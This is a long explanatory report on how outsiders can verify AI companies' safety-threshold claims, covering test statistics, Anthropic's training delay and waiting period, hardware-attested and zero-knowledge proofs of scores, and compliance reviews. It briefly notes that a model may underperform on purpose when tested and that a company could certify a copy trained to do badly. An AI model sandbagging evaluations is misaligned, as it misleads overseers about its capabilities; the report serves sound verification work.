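Finally, the outsider may have tested a different version of the model. A company may use a more capable version internally, or update the one it sells without changing its name. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A tester needs to establish which version answered the questions, but an ordinary customer account provides little evidence beyond the company's label.

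A model may also underperform when it is being tested, and its outputs alone may not reveal that it could have done better.

Outsiders with query access are well placed to catch a company that wrongly claims its model is below a threshold, but they would struggle to confirm a correct claim. Catching wrong claims is useful because a company that wants to release a model has a commercial reason to conclude that it is below the threshold. A regulator who wanted reassurance that a model was safe would need more evidence than query access can provide.

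#### The UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. One range required a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

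Those three successes show that the model could carry out the whole attack under the test conditions. But with only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent.

The seven failures show how easily a smaller study could have gone wrong. If the model's true success rate was 30 percent, a tester who made only three attempts had about a one in three chance of seeing no success. That tester could have reached the opposite conclusion from the institute's, despite having the same model, range and access.

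A range test of this kind requires query access but not the model's weights or activations. The testers give the model a goal, software runs the commands it returns, and the model sees the results. But the model wasn't generally available when the institute tested it. According to techtrenches.dev, a blog by a programmer who is sharply critical of Anthropic, the company had called Mythos too dangerous for the public that month and held it back until June. The institute could run the test only because Anthropic gave it early access.

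Knowing whether any safeguards were active would matter a great deal for interpreting the model's failures, but it matters little for the successes, because the model achieved those despite any safeguards in place.

The ranges lacked the active defenders that a real company might have, so finishing one doesn't prove that the model could take over a well-guarded network. If a threshold were defined by damage to real companies, somebody would still have to estimate how much harder a defended network is to attack. The test also can't verify most of the table, including when Anthropic ran its own evaluations, who read them, and who decided to limit the release. It is still useful because an outside body measured a dangerous capability itself instead of relying on the developer's figure.

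### How much a score can settle

Even a perfectly run test can fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Cybench, the set of hacking exercises in the example from Campos and colleagues, has 40 tasks. Suppose a company has promised to act when a model reaches 60 percent, and an outsider runs the test and sees the model solve 22, or 55 percent.

That appears to be below the threshold. But nobody is worried about these 40 exercises in particular. They stand in for a much larger set of similar tasks, and another 40 from the same set might have turned out somewhat easier or harder for the model. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result:

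*(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the observed score of 0.55, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95 percent confidence level. The resulting range is about 40 to 69 percent, so the model's true score could be well below or well above the threshold.

With 40 tasks, any score from 18 to 30 leaves the question open. More tasks would reduce the uncertainty. If the model solved 220 out of 400, which is also 55 percent, the range would narrow to about 50 to 60 percent, with the upper end just below the threshold. But good hacking exercises take skilled people a long time to write, and a company's threshold may refer to a specific benchmark that has only 40 tasks.

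The company can handle the remaining uncertainty by stating in advance whether it will act when the range includes the 60 percent threshold. Under a precautionary rule, it would act unless the whole range was below 60 percent, so 22 correct answers would trigger the safeguards. Under a rule that required proof of danger, it would act only if the whole range was above 60 percent, which would take at least 31 correct answers. Two companies with the same benchmark, threshold and score could therefore reach opposite conclusions while following their own rules. If the framework contains no such rule, an outsider who reproduces the score exactly still can't tell whether the company should have acted.

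A company could avoid the statistics by defining its threshold solely as a score on those 40 tasks. A score of 22 would then fall below the threshold of 24. The rule would be easy to check, but the company's duty to protect the public would depend on which tasks the benchmark's creators happened to include.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task, so an outsider who doesn't know that number can learn little from a published score. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on any one attempt, and the tester counts the task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the chance rises to 67 percent.

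#### Showing that a safeguard holds

A small test can also miss a broken promise about protections. Suppose a company has promised that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to misuse its model will succeed, and an outsider makes 50 attempts that all fail. If the true success rate were 2 percent, about 36 percent of such tests would still produce no successes.

To support the promise at the 95 percent level, the outsider needs enough attempts that a safeguard with a 1 percent failure rate would have stopped them all less than 5 percent of the time:

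*0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

To satisfy this, the outsider needs at least 299 attempts with no successes. If one attempt succeeds, the outsider needs 473 in total to support the same conclusion. A promise of 0.1 percent requires 2,995 attempts with no successes.

Disproving the promise can be much quicker. If an outsider plans five attempts and at least one succeeds, that is enough to reject a success rate of 1 percent or less at the same level of confidence. As with capabilities, outsiders can show that a problem exists much more easily than they can show that it doesn't.

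The test would also often fail safeguards that meet the promised standard. A safeguard that lets through 0.5 percent of attempts is twice as good as the promise requires, but it would block all 299 attempts only about 22 percent of the time. To be fairly confident of passing, a company would need a safeguard several times better than its stated standard. This is a legitimate reason for companies to prefer larger tests, but it also gives them a less legitimate reason to avoid stating a numerical standard.

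The conclusion holds only if the attempts are independent. Trying 299 slightly different wordings of one trick is closer to making one attempt than 299. The conclusion also covers only the kinds of attempt in the sample, so testing role-play and coded language doesn't show whether a method invented later would work. Attackers look for whatever works and share it, rather than choosing methods at random.

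Attackers also try more than once. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. So a company may keep its promise about individual attempts and still let most persistent attackers succeed, unless it detects and bans them first. The standard should describe the share of attackers who eventually succeed, which is harder for an outsider to measure.

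Banning attackers also makes safeguards harder for outsiders to test. A good monitoring system may close a tester's account after, say, twenty attempts, which is evidence that the monitoring works but ends the test. The testing may also breach the company's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours to protect researchers who test safeguards in good faith. Without one, an outsider may need the company's permission to run these tests.

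### The argument over black-box audits

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known general case against relying on queries in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. They compared this with white-box access, which covers the weights, activations and gradients (calculations that show how a small change would affect the output), and with outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as its methods, code, documentation and internal test results.

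Nobody can try every input, so a black-box auditor learns how the system responds to the questions they thought to ask and has little basis for predicting how it will respond to others. The auditor also can't easily examine the parts of a system separately. When a harmful request fails, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it, and these safeguards can break in different ways.

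With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, which is usually far more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also look for signs of dangerous knowledge in the activations, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring out abilities that earlier training suppressed. If a model still can't do a task after a competent team has fine-tuned it for that task, this is much better evidence that it lacks the ability than an ordinary failed test.

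Companies often object that outsiders with such access might leak or steal the model. Casper and colleagues replied that auditors could work on secure premises, use interfaces that allow deeper analysis without handing over the weights, and be legally bound to confidentiality. They also asked auditors to disclose what access they had, so that readers could interpret the results. This disclosure takes almost no effort, and readers should expect it whenever a model is described as "independently tested".

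In the 2026 tests of Mythos Preview, query access was enough to show that the model could complete an attack no earlier model had completed. Black-box tests can therefore provide useful evidence, which partly counters the claim in the title of the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. But the paper was mainly concerned with whether an audit could find all the serious problems, and three successful attacks provide little evidence about that.

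Brundage and colleagues, including Casper, have since argued that auditors should examine the company as well as the model. This includes its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Auditors would need governance records and interviews as well as access to model internals, with the extent of access depending on what they were trying to establish.

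Checking most of the claims in the table calls for what Casper and colleagues named outside-the-box access, a term that has had less attention than "black box". An auditor with the meeting minutes and test logs but no model weights could verify more of a typical threshold-triggered commitment than an auditor with the weights but no minutes.

White-box access also has limits, since no known method can rule out a dangerous capability by inspecting a large model's weights. Providing deep access of any kind also has drawbacks for companies. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for inviting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who are supposed to have access much like an employee's, but thinks neither company has fully provided that access. He attributes this partly to their wish to protect intellectual property, a concern that even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide would have.

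### Anthropic's fourteen days and six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two steps for which outsiders have neither records nor a model to query. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's recent actions as first steps towards following the rules he wants governments to adopt, and wrote that Anthropic hoped to formalize them over time.

CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that in one of these steps, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at developing future models. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. In the other step, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from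 a vast body of data.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay of six weeks or more. He said the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He promised to extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

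Both steps could be worthwhile. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei would like the law to require. But The Straits Times reports that he thinks even a limited wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and he may lengthen the wait.

#### What critics say nobody can see

Techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm either step. No outsider saw the original November date, and none will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also did not promise to have anyone check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model, or publish the record.

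The objection is correct as far as public evidence goes. Query access doesn't help, because customers will usually get a new model only after the 14 days have passed, and a model whose training hasn't started can't be queried. Outsiders can at best search public documents for contradictions, such as a talk in which an engineer describes using a model to work on the next generation three days after the first model was finished.

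The delay is especially hard to check because it involves a comparison with something that didn't happen. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January, that alone won't show that it had planned to start in November or why the plan changed. Large projects slip for many reasons, such as late chips or faulty software, and a company could describe a delay of that kind as caution. To confirm the full claim, an outsider would need a plan that Anthropic wrote before the decision, a record of when the run began, and some evidence of what worried the people who moved the date.

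The waiting period is easier to check in principle, but the rule leaves much to interpretation. Somebody has to decide which models advance the frontier and what day a model's training ended, since companies often keep refining a model after its main training. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, according to techtrenches.dev, so somebody also has to separate that work from capability research. For example, it isn't obvious whether an engineer would break the rule by using the new model to speed up a program that prepares data for both safety tests and the next training run.

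Anthropic could make the rule simpler to verify by narrowing the exemption. For 14 days, it could allow only a named list of safety and security staff to use the new model. An outsider with the access logs could then check that nobody else had used it, and would have to judge only what the people on the list had done. Techtrenches.dev notes that Amodei suggested an evaluator could judge where safety work ends and capability work begins. The suggestion is sensible, but it does not commit Anthropic to using an evaluator.

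Outsiders can partly check other recent steps. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, so a false claim of a pause would be easy to disprove. But outsiders can't see whether Anthropic has a finished model that it would otherwise have released. Techtrenches.dev points out that several Anthropic products came out in the months before the announcement, including two on 9 November. These releases don't contradict the pause, because Anthropic had trained those models earlier, but they do mean that the pause had little visible effect on what customers could buy.

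#### The evidence in the stock-market filing

The registration statement (S-1) that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 for its sale of shares is the one document in which a false statement could have cost the company money. Anyone can read it in the regulator's public database, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed in the risk factors section that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights.

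Techtrenches.dev treats this as the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. This inference is probably right, because the stage of training, the rough length and the security motive all match. But Amodei also gave better alignment as a reason, and the reported passage from the filing mentions only theft.

Under US law, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue the company if its registration statement misstated an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Even techtrenches.dev, which suspects that Anthropic times its safety announcements to suit its finances, accepts that this legal risk makes it likely that the company did move something. The disclosure also had a commercial cost. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors in the same filing that its safety measures "could slow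 our capability gains relative to competitors".

The filing is therefore better evidence than an essay alone, but it is still not very good evidence of the particular facts in question. According to the reports, it gives neither the original start date nor the new one, so outsiders couldn't check the six weeks even if "more than a month" is true. Companies also have a reason to disclose risk factors liberally, because investors can't later accuse them of hiding a risk they disclosed. A statement about a past event gives them less latitude than a warning about what "could" happen, but lawyers can still word it broadly.

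Liability to shareholders is also a poor check on this kind of claim. Securities law mainly protects investors from companies that make their business look better than it is. If Anthropic had invented the delay, its next model would have been further along than investors believed, and a shareholder would struggle to show that this had lost them money. The shares might fall later if the public learned of the deception, but the people the delay was meant to protect could not bring a securities claim unless they had also bought shares. A regulator can pursue a false statement on its own, but it would first need a reason to investigate.

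The filing can't support the 14-day rule in the same way. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the wait. Investors can sue over false statements by the chief executive of a listed company wherever he makes them, but for a statement like this one they would generally have to prove that he knew it was false or was reckless about it. A promise about future conduct also isn't false merely because the company later changes its mind. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the filing to mean that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. A month later Anthropic became more cautious and announced a unilateral waiting period, but it could as easily become less cautious.

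Anthropic could answer much of the criticism without revealing anything about the model. It could show a trusted outsider its training schedule before changing it, and show the same person the log entry for the day training began. Cryptographic methods might eventually do part of this without anyone having to trust the outsider. For the 14-day period, Anthropic could publish the date each model's training ended and have someone with access to the logs confirm who used the model afterwards. The company has already agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so METR may be a suitable outsider. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", yet the public has little choice but to trust Anthropic about a voluntary wait that only the company can observe.

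## Proving a test result without revealing the model

A test score should be easier to prove than a company's private schedule, because it comes from a computation that somebody could in principle repeat. In practice, companies won't give outsiders the model weights they would need to repeat it. There are also good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a company could train a model on them, and some questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves. Researchers have developed two ways to prove a score under these conditions, one using specially protected processors and the other using mathematics.

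Both start with a fingerprint of the weights, made with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string or build another file that matches it. A company can therefore publish the fingerprint without revealing the model, and it can't later pass off a different model as that one.

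### Testing inside a protected processor

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) proposed running the whole test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and on the program that asks and marks them.
2. The protected environment starts up from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement containing the key and a measurement of the software, so that everyone can check what is running.
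3. The company encrypts its weights for the environment and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test. Neither can read what the other sent.
4. The environment takes fingerprints of the weights, the program and the questions. It then runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test program can tamper with the measurements, and produces a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs a statement that ties the fingerprints to the score, and the environment publishes it in a public log.
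6. An outsider checks the signature with the hardware vendor's public key and compares the software measurement with the published version, which anyone can rebuild.

The outsider still has to trust whoever read the test. A marking program that printed "55 percent" for every model would get an equally valid signature, and the public sees only the program's fingerprint. In this design, the regulator is supposed to catch such a program. The auditor could also publish the test after retiring it so anyone could confirm that it matched the fingerprint.

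Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. To fit the model into memory, they quantized it, rounding each weight to four bits. The quantized model scored 51.4 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the original scored 58.9 percent on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU).

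The prototype processed only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, but the paper's own prices show that this figure is for an ordinary processor without the protected environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

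The loss of about seven points on MMLU is arguably a bigger problem for threshold claims than the cost. The protocol lets a company prove that it made the small model by quantizing the large one, but not that the two are equally capable. If the company tests the small model for a dangerous ability, the result is biased towards finding the large one safe.

Frontier models are also much larger than the one in the prototype. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than a hundred researchers in May, current protected hardware is typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The report adds that users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and that the hardware gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from what its H100 chip is meant to withstand, according to *Zero-knowledge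 proofs over inference*, by the consultancy noze. This is a problem if the company whose claim is in doubt also owns the building where the chip sits. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several vendors' hardware, so that each reader can choose which signature to believe. But each machine would then handle the secret weights and questions, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

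### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. Here the statement is that a set of weights with the published fingerprint gives a particular answer to a particular question, and the checker can verify this without trusting any chip.

It may seem odd that anyone could check a huge computation without redoing it. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, describe a classic example known as Freivalds' algorithm. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, or matrices. If a company claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*, the checker picks a random list of numbers *r* and tests whether

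*(rᵀA)B = rᵀC*

For grids of 10,000 by 10,000, the full product takes about a trillion multiplications by the usual method, while the check takes about 300 million. If even one entry of *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided that *r* comes from a large enough range. Zero-knowledge systems use related random checks to cover the entire computation, and add masking so that the checker learns nothing useful about the weights. (Merbaum and colleagues use a faster variant that costs the server almost nothing extra, but it needs public weights.)

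*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first full demonstration of this approach for test scores. The company runs the test normally and then generates a proof for each answer. It can publish all the proofs together, which exposes every answer, or add a further proof that reveals only the total. Later, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the company to prove that the answer came from weights with the same fingerprint. South and colleagues tried this on small models, including image classifiers and a language model built to replicate GPT-2 (2019).

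The computation required has fallen quickly since then. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than running the model. On 2 November, Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype that it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters and appears to be the largest model for which anyone has published such proofs. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that generating the proofs took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. An earlier system, VerInf, had needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

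Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second, and that each 1,024-token request produces a proof of about 19 megabytes, which takes 17 seconds to check on a 24-thread processor. The company must first spend 39 minutes preparing its commitment to the weights, which then covers about 16 million requests. The proving speed depends on proving many requests together, and Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds for a single request.

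At these rates, a multiple-choice test with 200 questions of about 1,000 tokens each would take half an hour to prove on one chip and just under an hour to check. Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle for a test like that. But FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, and a model working on a hacking exercise can easily use many times that amount as it reads files, runs commands and studies the results. The proof also covers only the model's replies, so the auditor would need other evidence that the target computer responded as the company said.

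Other systems handle longer texts but have different limitations. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove replies from closed models without changing how companies run them, but its main reported proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and part of its zero-knowledge argument is unfinished. A start-up called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, but noze found in August that the company had released nothing that would let others repeat the measurement.

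Most of these systems prove the output of a slightly different model from the one a company would normally run. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of operations can change the result, so FlashProve and Sable substitute versions that use whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version of Llama 4 Maverick, no reply matched that version's top choice at every position. Test scores may be affected less, since Solberg found that two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their normal MMLU scores. Still, a company whose model scores a point below a threshold would need to show that the substitution wasn't the reason.

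These proofs also make it harder to keep the questions secret, because the company generates the proof itself and so has to see them. Protected hardware can hide the questions from the company. With these proofs, the auditor could instead release the questions only after the company has published the model's fingerprint, when it is too late to train that model on them. The auditor would then need new questions for the next model.

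### Checking which model the public gets

Even a sound proof of a test score doesn't show that the company sells the model it tested. With a system like FlashProve, the company could attach a proof to each reply and let customers compare it with the fingerprint from the test. Ticong notes that customers would have to get the fingerprint from a trusted party other than the service they are checking.

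An outsider without such proofs can use statistics. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the tester sends the same prompts many times to the public service and to a reference copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. If two sets from the same model would rarely differ that much by chance, the tester concludes that the service is running something other than the reference model.

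*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to unofficial sellers of access to well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, the answers that one seller attributed to GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed detectably from the official ones. The study set the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, which is reasonable for one comparison, but a tester who made eight independent comparisons of honest services would have about a 34 percent chance of at least one false alarm. According to the study, passing doesn't certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

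For a threshold claim, the reference sample has to come from the model that the company evaluated. An evaluator with early access could save a sample of its answers and compare them with the public model's after launch. A difference wouldn't prove that the company had swapped models, because a new filter or hidden instruction can also change the answers. If the evaluator tested a version with the safeguards off, its answers should differ from the public version's anyway.

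### A certificate for a score below 60 percent

In the earlier Cybench example, a company promised to act if its model reached 60 percent on the 40 hacking exercises, and the model solved 22, or 55 percent. If the company now published a certificate from protected hardware that tied this score to the model's fingerprint, the certificate would settle some questions about the company's claim but leave others open.

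| Question | What the certificate establishes |
|---|---|
| Did this model get this score on this test? | Yes, if the hardware is sound and somebody trustworthy has read the test |
| Had the company run the test by the date in the public log? | Yes, if nobody can alter the log |
| Did the testers get the model's best performance? | No, though it fixes the instructions, tools and number of attempts for anyone allowed to read the program |
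| Does the test measure the danger? | No |
| Is this the model that the public or the company's staff use? | No, without further proofs that link their copies to the fingerprint |
| Did the company leave a more capable model untested? | No |
| Did the company do what it promised? | No |

The certificate is most useful for confirming when the test took place, which an outsider would otherwise need company records to check. It is much weaker evidence that the model is below the threshold, because a genuine score can be low when testers do a poor job of bringing out the model's abilities.

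A fingerprint also identifies one exact set of weights, while people usually use "a model" to cover several versions. The version with its safeguards off has different weights from the version on sale, and so a different fingerprint. If the company certifies one and sells the other, somebody has to establish how they are related. A dishonest company could train a copy to do badly on hacking exercises and certify that copy instead.

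Untested models are harder still to deal with, since a certificate for one model can't show how many others the company has. Some researchers at the AViD workshop are developing ways to find out what a data centre is doing, for example by measuring the power its chips use. But these methods are at an early stage and so far can at best distinguish broad types of work.

The company might also run the test several times and publish only the lowest score. Suppose the model has a 65 percent chance of solving each exercise, independently of the others. It would then score below 60 percent on about 20 percent of runs, so a company that made ten runs would have about a 90 percent chance of getting at least one certificate with a score below 60 percent. The protocol from Schnabl and colleagues makes this difficult, because the auditor has to supply the encrypted test for each new environment and would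 notice the repetitions. With a public test and a zero-knowledge proof, the company could repeat the test without anyone else knowing. The rules for a certificate should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and require the company to publish every score.

### Whether any company does this

No frontier company appears to use any of these methods to support a claim about a threshold. Anthropic has done the most visible work on them. It publicly committed to building a prototype that could tie outputs to a specific set of weights, and FlashProve is such a prototype. According to Infobae, Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could use it to confirm that the model they test is the one on offer. But UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor other laboratories plan to implement it. Anthropic also warns that its paper, formal proofs and running code may not match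 exactly, according to Help Net Security.

Companies use or study protected hardware for other purposes. Google's Private AI Compute, which noze describes as already in production, checks that its servers are running approved software before giving them credentials. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research that aims to protect the company's weights and its users' data. The same hardware features could support a certified test, but publishing a score would not help a company prevent theft.

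Companies can start publishing hashes of their model files without waiting for faster proofs. Hashing takes very little computation, even for a very large model. If a company put a hash in a public log whenever it tested a model, an auditor could check a year later whether the files on the company's servers were the ones it had tested.

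## Compliance reviews, audits and embedded evaluators

A public log of hashes helps only if somebody later compares it with the files on the company's servers and with the memos and approvals that went with each model. In a compliance review, an outsider does this kind of checking to see whether a company follows its own safety framework. An adequacy review is an assessment of whether the framework, if followed, would control the risk well enough.

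*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the first practical guide to such reviews. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning them. Much of the guide covers how to design a review, because a company could truthfully announce that "an independent firm has reviewed our compliance" whether the firm had spent an afternoon with the company's public documents or several months with its staff.

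### What a review can be made of

Homewood and colleagues pose six questions about any review and suggest three sets of answers, from the cheapest to the most thorough.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the subject |
| Which sources? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
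| How does the reviewer judge compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a light set of controls | Against a comprehensive set of controls |
| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result to the public, a summary to key stakeholders | A summary to the public, detailed results to key stakeholders |
| What follows from a breach? | No delay to anything | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
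| When? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Accountants at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of checking whether staff followed a procedure, but they are badly placed to judge the quality of a biology test. Evaluators at an organisation like METR can judge the test but have done far less procedural checking. This is presumably why the fuller versions combine the two. Consultancies, law firms and specialist auditors of AI or computer security could also take part.

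The choice of sources probably matters most. Suppose again that a company has promised to put safeguards in place before releasing a model that could help novices make a biological weapon. Structural sources, such as organisation charts, can show a reviewer that the company has a safety committee. Procedural sources, such as internal reports, might include the assessment that the committee received. The reviewer needs operational sources, such as interviews with the committee's members, to learn whether they had read the assessment before launch day. Technical sources, such as the monitoring system and its code, can show whether the promised filter was running.

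A minimalist review therefore couldn't establish that the company ran its tests on time, that the right people approved the release, or that the safeguards were in place. It might still be a sensible first step for a company that has never allowed a review, but outsiders should give it very little weight as evidence that the company kept its commitments.

Judging compliance is harder than it sounds because frameworks contain so much vague wording. A reviewer can apply the text as it stands, or translate it into a list of controls and check each one. OpenAI's duty to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk might become a control such as "the Safety Advisory Group recorded its view of each safeguard before launch". A reviewer can check that in an hour. But the record would exist even if the group's view was wrong, so a company could pass every control without having reduced the risk much. It also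 matters who writes the controls. If the company does, it can write easy ones, and if the reviewer does, the company can object that it never promised any such thing. Publishing the list would at least let readers see what "compliant" meant. (Homewood and colleagues also describe a third approach, in which the reviewer rates how mature each of the company's processes is.)

Even the comprehensive version doesn't stop everything until the company complies in full, which seems right. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days late, and that would not have justified delaying a release. The company and the reviewer should agree which areas are key before the review starts, because afterwards the company will be tempted to call any area it failed in minor.

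Annual reviews are infrequent relative to how quickly the industry changes. Anthropic issued five new framework texts between January and July 2026, so a reviewer who arrived in August would have to compare each decision with the text in force when it was made. The reviewer might also find a breach long after the model had gone on sale. Homewood and colleagues list event-based reviews as another option. A review before every major release could affect the release decision, but the reviewer would work under the same deadline as everyone else.

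Reviews are worth the trouble partly because they change behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees do better work when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. Reviews could also help with the marginal-risk clauses, under which a company may weaken its safeguards because a rival has none. Each company now has to guess at its rival's protections, and a credible review of the rival would make it harder to rely on whichever guess is convenient.

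### How far to trust an audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach an AI Assurance Level (AAL) to their findings, so that readers know how much the auditors took on trust. Auditors working at higher levels should get more access to sources such as model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Status in January 2026 |
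|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on the company's information and mainly assess a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risk across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
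| AAL-4 | Auditors can check enough to rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

A comprehensive compliance review would probably reach about AAL-2. The reviewer would see operational and technical records, but would still have to assume that most of them were genuine. That may be good enough for many purposes, because most breaches at a company that wants to keep its commitments will result from haste or confusion, and people who break a rule by accident don't usually falsify records.

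Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, not just confirm that the company applied the ones it picked. They say the company should be able to correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 tested both ideas.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's treatment of this kind of risk in its February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had used a survey about its staff's use of models, but METR thought the sample size, framing and coarse questions made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

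In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet made it twice as fast. METR also had access to the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an article on a consultancy's website, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

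The public sentence was accurate given Anthropic's central estimate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close that estimate was to the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider had to read both documents to discover this, because testing Claude would not have revealed it.

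#### What METR had access to

METR made its own measurement at the same time. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned blog post.

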